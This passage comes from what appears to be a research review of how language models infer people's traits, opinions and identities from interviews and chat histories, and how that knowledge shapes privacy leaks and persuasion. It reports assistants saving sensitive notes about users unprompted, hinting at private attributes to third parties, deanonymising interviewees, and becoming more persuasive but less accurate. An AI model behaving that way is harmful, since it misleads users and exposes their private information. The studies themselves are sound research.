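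Newer models do worse when the conversation isn't designed to reveal personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of 102 interviews in which people spent about 15 minutes answering five fixed questions about recent events in their lives. The correlations between GPT-4o's trait scores and the participants' self-reports ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. The sample was 94% male.

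*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), by the same researchers, then tested three other models on 518 interviews led by people. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, which corresponds to 0.05 bits. In a separate test with a smaller version of GPT-4o, correlations were higher with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) than with the full interview.

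These results may understate what the models could do. The questionnaire was a noisy standard, with only two items per trait, and the researchers removed punctuation and some words from the transcripts before the models read them. But Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) also found modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.31, when they combined inferences from several models and points in time. Asking questions aimed at personality, as in the trials by Peters and Matšenas, appears to matter more than using a newer model. However, the studies used different people, questionnaires and lengths of text, so comparing them can't cleanly separate the two effects.

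The most demanding test of newer models required them to predict people's decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had DeepSeek models interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. Each interview had ten open-ended questions, then three to five more that the model chose after reading the answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to divide money or whether to put loyalty before honesty, and OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the interview transcripts.

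| What GPT-5 knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants gave the right answer 40.7% of the time, so an hour of questioning provided no measurable information about these decisions. The sample was small, but the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points over GPT-5 with no information about the participant.

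The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. It made two guesses at each person's type in the Myers-Briggs system, which has 16 types. The interviews raised the share of people for whom one of the guesses was right from 32.6% to 54.3%.

To find out why GPT-5 failed to predict people's decisions, Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives, so GPT-5 could not have corrected most of its errors by reading the interviews more carefully.

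Adaptive follow-ups did not solve this problem. For 26 participants, the researchers also tried asking everyone the same four follow-up questions. GPT-5 was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The interviewer chose its adaptive follow-ups to explore whatever was unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged in the earlier answers. It did not calculate which questions would best help predict answers to the dilemmas, and the trial did not test whether an interviewer that did so would learn more.

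## Long interviews: how closely a simulation matches the person

Longer spoken interviews have been much more useful for predicting opinions than Su and colleagues' written interviews were for predicting decisions. The main evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed each of 1,052 participants for about two hours and based their simulations on those interviews.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

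An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice asked 99 scripted questions about people's lives and views, starting with their life story, and an average of 82 follow-up questions. Park and colleagues took the script from an existing study, the American Voices Project, so that they could not tailor it to the survey answers they wanted to predict.

Each scripted question had a time limit, within which GPT-4o decided after every reply whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails, but if they answered a question about work with "I am a dentist", it moved on.

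Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. They then completed the General Social Survey and a Big Five questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the interview transcript and up to four survey questions at a time, and asked it to predict the person's answers. They excluded 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, leaving 150. Including those 27 would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based simulations from 69.4% to 72.4%.

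### Half the distance to the retest

People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, 20.2 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The last column shows how much of that gap each method closed.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
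| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with training on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 75.2% came from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Without this training, it scored 69.0% from the same interviews and surveys. With the training but only demographic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%. The training was therefore much more useful when the model also had detailed information about the individual.

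The researchers also asked Opus 5.5 to estimate the probability of each answer for 200 of the participants. Demographic facts reduced the squared error of these estimates by 3% compared with a forecast based only on how the whole sample had answered. The interview reduced it by 21%, and the interview and surveys together reduced it by 28%.

On questions with ordered answers, such as how much confidence someone has in the press, the predictions from interviews and surveys had an estimated correlation of 0.64 with people's underlying opinions as they first reported them. The correlation between people's two sets of answers was 0.76. If the underlying opinions are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to 0.38 and 0.62 bits of information per question.

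### Where the 85% comes from

People often quote a figure of 85% from the 2024 version of this study. This is a normalised accuracy, the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' retest agreement, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The current version reports that interview-based simulations using GPT-4o, the model in the original analysis, were right 65.6% of the time, or 83% after normalising.

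Normalising also makes weak predictions look good. Always guessing the most common answer scores 75% on this measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). The interview-based simulations with Opus 5.5 score 88%, which is only 13 points higher than a method that uses no information about the individual.

Even a high score would show only that a simulation can fill in a questionnaire as the person would. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) treats this as one part of resembling someone, and separates it from convincing, over a long period, a judge who knows the person well.

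### Personality and behaviour

The interviews also improved predictions of personality. Park and colleagues report that interview-based predictions correlated with people's Big Five scores at 0.83, compared with 0.73 for predictions based on demographic facts. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the correlation to 0.86. When people retook the test themselves, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

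These correlations compare the five trait scores within each person. They can be high even if the system has little information about any individual, because most people share some of the same pattern, such as scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Predictions from demographic facts reached 0.73, even though their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample's average scores for everyone.

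Comparing people with each other on each trait is a stricter test. The interview-based predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's scores, compared with 0.86 for the retest. A correlation of 0.56 corresponds to 0.27 bits per trait, while 15 turns of typed chat in the trial by Peters and colleagues provided 0.16 bits. About 180 spoken questions thus provided less than twice as much information about personality as a short chat designed to assess it. The studies used different people and models, but the comparison suggests that an interview about someone's whole life is a slow way to measure five traits.

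The interview did not improve predictions of people's choices in five games involving money. In one game, participants decided how much of $3 to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across the five games was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when the average choice was used as the prediction. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

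Within each game, the interview-based predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's choices, which is about 0.01 bits of information. When people were retested, their choices had a correlation of 0.44 with their earlier ones, so they were fairly inconsistent, but the predictions still missed much of what was consistent. When Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts for clues to how people would play, it found a basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that interviews reveal little about decisions.

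The simulations also made people seem more politically consistent than they are. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.38 in simulations that used interviews and surveys. A simulation would be more likely to miss a conservative participant's support for gun permits, for example. Across eight such distortions, the interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people.

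Still, the model learned about individuals. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with a generic one given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographic facts matched the generic one 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic one 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. When these richer simulations differed from the generic answer, they matched the person 67% of the time.

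### What a shorter interview would lose

To find out how much of the two-hour interview mattered, Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the questions and replies from every transcript. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20% was equivalent to 24 minutes of interview, or roughly 36 questions and 1,300 words from the participant.

Those 24 minutes provided 6.7 of the 9 points of accuracy that the full interview added over demographic facts alone. The other 96 minutes added 2.3 points, so accuracy rose about a twelfth as fast. An earlier test with GPT-4o and 100 participants showed a similar pattern. Accuracy stayed between 63.5% and 64.3% until the researchers had deleted 60% of the interview, and dropped to 62.0% when they deleted 80%.

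A real 24-minute interview with the same script would probably do worse. The deletions were random, so the remaining questions still covered most topics, including politics, religion and health. Under the script's time limits, the first 24 minutes would cover the person's life story, family and friends, and only just reach their neighbourhood.

The interview's exact wording mattered even less than its length. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, the simulations kept 91% of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. An assistant could therefore get most of the predictive benefit of a long conversation by keeping notes on it. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out that in another dataset, Twin-2K-500, summaries of people's survey answers predicted less accurately than the full records.

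Surveys can also be faster than interviews. Participants took a median of 55 minutes to complete the surveys, games and experiments, and the survey answers alone predicted opinions as well as the two-hour interview did. But this depended on having answers to closely related questions. In the GPT-4o test, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 60.2% when the model was given no answers from the same part of the survey as the question it was predicting, compared with 64.0% for the interview.

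### When 500 answers add almost nothing

The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains the answers of the 2,058 Americans who served as personas in the study by Wang, Wu and Zeevi. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it includes 279 questions from personality tests, 85 on cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences, as well as behavioural experiments and a pricing study. Researchers use these records to build "digital twins", simulations of particular people.

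According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the retest figure. This normalised score is nearly the same as the one for Park and colleagues' interviews, but the two studies used different questions and measures of accuracy, so we can infer little about which method works better.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers gave a model each person's complete record, which included hundreds of answers, and had it predict their responses in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% when it had only a few demographic facts such as age and sex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 62.9% on the same measure.

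Park and colleagues may have found a large benefit where this test did not because their interviews and surveys covered many of the subjects they wanted to predict, while the twins had to predict behaviour in new settings. The economic games support this explanation, because two hours of talk about other subjects did not help predict behaviour in them either. The age of the model seems a less likely explanation, since Park and colleagues' interviews raised accuracy from 56.2% to 65.6% even with GPT-4o.

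Other studies find that more data doesn't guarantee a more individual prediction. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) warns that covering more topics is not enough to make a twin faithful. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires, and found that many models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

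### Whether the retest is a ceiling

A system can be right more often than people repeat themselves, as in the example of the woman who says yes on eight days out of ten. On the survey's yes-or-no questions, participants repeated their answers 88.4% of the time. A system that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right between 88.4% and 93.8% of the time, depending on how unevenly the inconsistency is spread across people and questions. The simulations that used both interviews and surveys were right 83.8% of the time.

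However, the retest may make people look more consistent than they are, because some participants could remember their answers from two weeks earlier. Park and colleagues compared their retest with estimates from earlier surveys that questioned the same people every two years. Those estimates separated errors from real changes of mind. For the 131 questions the studies shared, the average correlation was 0.81 in the retest and 0.73 in the earlier estimates. If memory explains part of the difference, the best achievable accuracy is lower than the retest suggests.

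Accuracy also depends on when the person gave the answers being predicted. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.5% with the interview alone and from 72.8% to 70.7% with the surveys added, so the benefit of adding the surveys shrank by about a third. Some of what the model learned from the survey answers was probably specific to the first sitting, such as the person's mood or how carefully they were reading.

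### What better questions could add

The interviewer chose follow-up questions to get fuller answers to the scripted ones. It did not calculate which questions would best predict the survey answers, and it spent time on lodgers, monthly bills and tax returns. Opus 5.5 judged that the transcripts stated or implied the answer to 72% of survey questions about how people see themselves, but to only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Questions about these attitudes made up 97 of the 150 in the survey.

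An interviewer that maximised expected information gain would probably spend more time on attitudes. A random fifth of the interview kept 74% of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts, so a well-chosen fifth should do better. Adding the surveys to the interview brought another 3.4 points, so more relevant information can also raise the final accuracy.

Better questions would close only part of the gap, though. Training Qwen on other people's answers improved its accuracy by 6.2 points without any new information about the person, so some of the difficulty lies in interpreting what people have already said. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer made no difference. Newer models help. In a test with 50 participants, GPT-6.1 Sol was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but it only matched Opus 5.5.

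The evidence on adaptive questions is also mixed. In the persona study, greedy selection outperformed a good fixed list only at first. Su and colleagues cite three studies in which AI-led follow-up questions improved the quality or coverage of survey answers, but none showed that they improved predictions. Designing an interview to maximise information may therefore do more to save time than to improve accuracy, although none of these studies tested such an interview over two hours.

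Predicting how people behave with money may require a different kind of question. Park and colleagues suggest asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others. A few such questions might improve predictions of behavior in the economic games more than another hour of life-story interviewing would.

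## Records of real use: what assistants learn without probing

Many people write to their assistant for months about their work, health and families, though few would sit through a two-hour interview to help it understand them. Several teams have asked people to donate their ChatGPT histories and have tested what a reader could work out about the donors.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal details in 35% of donated conversations, and participants revealed a wider range of details over time. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found them in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. This count was generous because the researchers told the language model that did the counting to assume that whatever users asked about concerned them, so a remark about blocking adverts in Firefox counted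 as personal information about habits. People rarely stated their age (1.5% of the flagged messages) or gender (0.3%). More than half of the flagged messages were about jobs and education, habits, or moods and personality.

### Guessing country, gender and age

To test how much a model could infer without explicit self-descriptions, Zaman and Garimella used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read the remaining messages of 1,057 people, starting with the oldest, and guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket. It guessed again after every further 5% of the history. The paper doesn't make clear whether place names, which would make country easier to guess, stayed in the text.

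| Share of the history read | Country correct | Gender correct | Age bracket correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 43.1% | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 58.6% | 72.8% | 43.4% |
| 25% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| 100% | 81.1% | 76.1% | 52.0% |

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) appears to study the same 1,057 people and reports a median of 427 messages per user. The first 5% would then be about 21 messages, minus any that the filter removed. Those messages produced two-thirds of the eventual improvement for gender, 41% for country and 28% for age. The second half of the history added 3.5 points for country and almost nothing for gender or age.

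The result for gender is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the users were men. From the counts of right and wrong guesses, we can calculate that the model's final guess provided about 0.17 of a possible 0.93 bits of information on a user's gender. The guess about country provided roughly 1.3 of 1.9 bits. Country was easier to guess partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese.

Zaman and Garimella also report that the first 5% was enough for the model to settle on the median user's gender and country. But that median covers only users for whom the model settled on the right answer, including men it might have called men on very little evidence.

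The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations to see how it reached its guesses. The model tended to take technical topics as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, and it got the country wrong for a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, often choosing the United States or Britain.

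More text did little to correct these assumptions. The model recognised 46% of the women after a quarter of their messages and 50% after all of them. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. A misspecified model can fail to improve however much text it is given, although a company with millions of users could correct some of the errors by comparing the model's guesses with the ages and countries in its account records.

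Of the Indian users, 212 also donated their Google and YouTube histories, so the researchers could compare ChatGPT with these older sources of data. ChatGPT messages gave the best predictions of age, education and voting preference. Google searches were best for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion, since people look up prayers and rituals there.

### Personality from months of chats

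For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, about 93 each. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort people into three groups on each of the Big Five personality traits. It did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which suggests that it did not in others.

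The clearest example is extraversion. When the model read chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the three groups were equally large, random guessing would be right 33% of the time and the model 48% of the time, a gain of about 0.07 bits of information.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports for Euronews a higher accuracy of up to 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, and longer histories gave better results. With three equal groups and evenly spread errors, 61% would be 0.23 bits. GPT-4 averaged 0.16 bits per trait in 15 turns when its task was to assess personality, so dozens of ordinary chats may reveal little more about a trait than one short conversation designed to measure it. The comparison is rough because 61% was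 the best result rather than the average, and a larger model might have learned more from the same chats.

### Health, and the notes ChatGPT kept

Zaman and Hoque had Llama 3.3 look for personal health information in 179,057 conversations, and it found some in 21%. About 40% of these cases were details such as age, gender or occupation that people gave as context for a question about health or fitness. Another 16% described symptoms, and 8% concerned stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness or sexually transmitted infections. When two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions, they agreed with 94%.

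The share depends heavily on the definition. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) labelled 9% of conversations as about health and 3.5% as about mental health. A quarter of its 766 participants scored 10 or more on a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Even if every conversation about mental health had come from these participants, at least 85% of their ChatGPT conversations were about other things.

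For a long time, ChatGPT kept a list of short notes about each user, called memories, and used them in later conversations. These notes are a written model of the user, and people who exported their data could share them with researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,050 notes in the histories of 65 people, an average of about 32 each. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 notes from 766 people, an average of about 9 each.

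In both studies, ChatGPT had saved about 95% of the notes without being asked. Both teams identified requests by words such as "remember" or "store", so a user who wrote "call me Sam from now on" would count as not having asked. Even so, ChatGPT saved most notes unprompted unless such missed requests were very common.

OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information, such as facts about health, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the notes of 35% of their participants. Just over half of the notes contained psychological information, such as a goal, a belief or an emotion. One recorded that the user was afraid of failure, especially when making big career decisions. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the notes, and its labels for personal data matched human ones only 74% of the time.

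The researchers judged that 84% of the notes were based directly on what the user had said. ChatGPT therefore seems to have built most of this written model by copying down statements, with comparatively little inference about traits. But the notes captured only some of what the chats contained. The researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and found that taking a note from every message would have exposed even more sensitive information.

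In Zaman and Hoque's data, symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, where ages, occupations and similar background facts dominated. They argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits and give examples, such as a note about a user's "persistent dry cough", but these totals don't show that this is typical. The share of items with a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6% in both conversations and memory.

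Their estimate of how many notes concern health is also uncertain. They classify 2,899 notes (41%) as health disclosures. On their scale, any personal health disclosure should score above "no risk", but only 1,291 notes (18%) do.

### What the main assistants keep now

In 2026 OpenAI announced a background process for ChatGPT's memory called "dreaming", which draws on many conversations to keep an up-to-date picture of the user. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of the separate notes. Users could switch back to the old system, but as far as the researchers could tell, the data export no longer included the notes. The studies of memory therefore describe an older system, and outsiders can't easily repeat them on the new one.

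Dash and colleagues write that Claude and Gemini can also carry information from one conversation to another. Zaman and Hoque describe Claude as relying mainly on files and instructions that the user manages, but they cite a paper about Anthropic's coding tool, so this may not hold for the ordinary chatbot. They write that Gemini can combine its memory with data from other Google services, such as email and calendars. They found no memory field in the exports from either assistant and could not compare them with ChatGPT.

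There is less evidence on advertising. Zaman and Garimella write that chatbot companies are introducing sponsored placements and behavioural targeting, but the news report they cite is from 2024, when OpenAI was still exploring the idea. They measured what a model could infer from chats and did not examine what any advertiser receives or what a company does with its inferences.

An export shows what the user and the assistant wrote, but not what the assistant's internal state represents about the user, or whether the company has calculated a score for her age or income and stored it elsewhere. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it also did not always notify them when it saved something to memory.

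### What an assistant's messages reveal to others

An assistant that knows its user can also reveal that knowledge by accident. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant booking a work trip for someone with diabetes. The assistant never mentions the illness, but it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the coordinator can guess from these requests that the traveler has diabetes.

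To measure how often this happens, the researchers invented 10 people and gave each a memory of 27 everyday facts. They then added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, a religion or money trouble, and had an assistant answer a routine message about a hotel, a journey, a meal or a meeting. Another language model read only the reply and tried to guess private facts about the user. The researchers left out cases where the recipient needed the sensitive information to make the arrangements. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the model named the same attribute when the memory contained nothing pointing to it.

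| Assistant | Attribute guessed, ordinary instructions | Attribute guessed, told not to overshare | Attribute stated outright, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.7% | 23.9% | 2.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 59.7% | 33.4% | 14.7% |

The table counts only the recipient's top guess. When told not to overshare, most of the assistants nearly stopped naming the attribute, but they still left clues. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason longer did not solve the problem either.

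Removing the names of attributes such as diabetes from memory made almost no difference. When the records only implied them, for example by listing insulin and glucose monitors, the recipient's success rate with GPT-6.1 Sol was 20.6%, compared with 21.0% when the attributes were named. A user who deletes the word "diabetes" from her assistant's memory may gain little if her purchases remain there.

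A single real message would reveal less than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues had each assistant write five replies and counted a leak if any of them led to a correct guess. They also told the recipient model to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk has little reason to do. But a company that receives many messages from the same assistant could combine the clues.

### Putting a name to a transcript

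Ordinary text can also identify the person who wrote it. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work, then used language models with web search to find the specific work discussed in six of them.

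Some of the six had described a thesis, which has a single author. For others, the match led to a list of co-authors, which may leave some uncertainty about which one was interviewed. If eight co-authors are equally likely to be the interviewee, three of the 33 bits needed to single out one person are still missing.

The interviewer had helped make the scientists identifiable. In several cases, the scientists gave only part of the story at first, and follow-up questions brought out details that together pointed to one project. The interviewer was asking how people use AI in their research, and nothing suggests that it was trying to identify them.

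Li checked the matches by hand against the methods, results, timelines and teams described in the interviews, and rejected one of the seven to which the model had given its highest confidence ratings. But no participant confirmed a match. Lermen and colleagues, who named nine scientists from the same collection, write that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either attempt.

Li told Anthropic about the results a day after the release and suggested taking the transcripts down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

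### Linking accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues also ran larger tests in which they knew the right answers. They removed names and links from about 89,000 accounts on the forum Hacker News, then tried to find the accounts belonging to the people in 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they set the system to answer only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45% of the people. The best method without a language model found 0.1%.

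Picking one account out of 89,000 takes 16.4 bits of information, about half of the 33 needed to single out anyone alive. The other half comes from already knowing that the person has an active Hacker News account. If the person could be anywhere online, the same text would have to supply about twice as much information.

The system finds a smaller share of people as the pool grows, but the decline is gradual. At 90% precision (nine in ten of the names it gave were right), it found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the full pool, which is about 90 times larger, or 6.5 bits. The researchers project that it would find about 27% in a pool of 100 million, but this is tentative because that pool is more than a thousand times the largest they tested.

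The amount a person has written matters more. In another test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two halves using only the films each person had discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Many users discuss the same popular film, so it takes a longer list to tell them apart, and a list of ten can be close to unique.

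These tests probably make identification look easier than it is. As before, the Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would. Every person was also in the pool. If someone has no account there, any match the system offers is wrong. Lermen and colleagues therefore put more weight on how rarely the system names the wrong person, which they expect to hold up better outside the tests than the share of people it finds.

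### Who chose the questions

Donated histories have an advantage over chatbot experiments because people wrote the messages for their own purposes, usually long before a researcher asked to see them, and so were not performing for a study. But people chose whether to donate, and those with embarrassing histories may have kept them private. About two-thirds of the donors Zaman and Garimella studied were men, and the group was also younger and more used to technology than the population of their countries.

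The researchers had no control over the conversations in these histories. A user may mention her age because she wants a suitable exercise plan, or because ChatGPT asked for it. Zaman and Garimella discarded the assistant's side of the conversations before analysing them, as did Zaman and Hoque, so neither study distinguishes the two cases or establishes that the assistants weren't probing.

Researchers could use the exports, which contain both sides of each conversation, to count how often a personal detail follows a question from the assistant. They could also judge whether the task required the answer. But people who get many questions may differ from those who get few. Someone planning a divorce, for example, needs to explain more than someone converting a recipe. To find out how much the questions add, researchers have to randomly assign who gets them, as in the trial that compared a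 probing GPT-4 with an ordinary assistant.

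## Persuasion trials: what a system gains from knowing its user

The worry about assistants that model their users depends on three premises: a system can learn about a user quickly, its knowledge changes what it says, and the change leads the user to act against her own interests. In live trials, chatbots collected facts such as age and job quickly but learned traits slowly. To test the other two premises, researchers have to compare a system that has information about the user with an otherwise identical system without it. Some well-known studies of persuasion leave out this comparison or have too few participants for it.

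### How knowledge changes a system's replies

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) simulated 9,000 conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. One language model played a customer with a particular personality, such as extraverted or disagreeable, and another played the booking assistant. Two more models scored the conversations from 1 to 5.

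| What the assistant had to go on | Fit to the customer's personality | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No information about personality | 2.22 | 4.71 |
| Whatever it could infer from the conversation | 2.70 | 4.61 |
| A description of the personality | 3.40 | 4.54 |

Inferring the personality raised the fit by 0.48 points, about 40% of the 1.18 points gained from having the description. Fit measures how far the assistant adapted its tone, pacing and recommendations, not whether the customer was better off. When the judging models compared pairs of conversations, they predicted that customers would prefer the assistant that inferred the personality in 52% of pairs and the one that had the description in 43%.

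The description harmed the assistant's performance most with disagreeable customers. Two of the three models tested copied the customer's hostile tone, and overall the judges preferred an assistant with no information about the customer by 68% to 32%. With reserved customers, even the description barely changed the assistant's behaviour.

What a model knows about its user can also affect whether it agrees with her. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information makes models more emotionally aligned with the user, and that its effect on how independently they judge depends on the role they are playing.

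So what a system knows does change what it says. Whether the change makes the system more persuasive is harder to establish.

### Six facts about a debating opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

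GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. This figure combines the effect of facing GPT-4 rather than a human with the effect of the facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than the human, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The same facts did not measurably help human opponents.

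The original paper described the 49% as statistically significant because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to narrow that range.

### A much larger trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation: putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts, and training a second model to pick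 the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Together, the three methods moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method gained more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
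| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. If that relationship is causal, personalising a conversation had about the same effect as adding one or two claims. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company could therefore mislead people without knowing anything about them.

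*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier experiment with written messages, found no advantage from tailoring them with GPT-4, even when the researchers supplied more attributes about each reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the overall evidence mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or no effects in others.

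### Shares, floods and relationships

Three trials from 2026 tested personalisation outside politics, and their results point in different directions.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued for a randomly assigned ranking. Afterwards, they ranked the companies again. For half the participants, the model linked its arguments to their circumstances and values, including their age, job, income and household. This personalization did not change the recommendation or the evidence.

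With these links, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Rankings moved closer to the model's by an average of 1.48 units with the links and 0.98 without them, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 4. However, participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the model's ranking by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. Personalisation may have changed how people ordered three similar options without changing how they would invest.

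Rahman and colleagues also had the model match its style to some participants' personalities, but this did not reliably change their decisions. The result matters for user modelling because personality is the slower of the two to learn.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that personal references could make an assistant less persuasive. They gave 407 people in Britain a story about a fictional city where experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some participants got explanations with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies.

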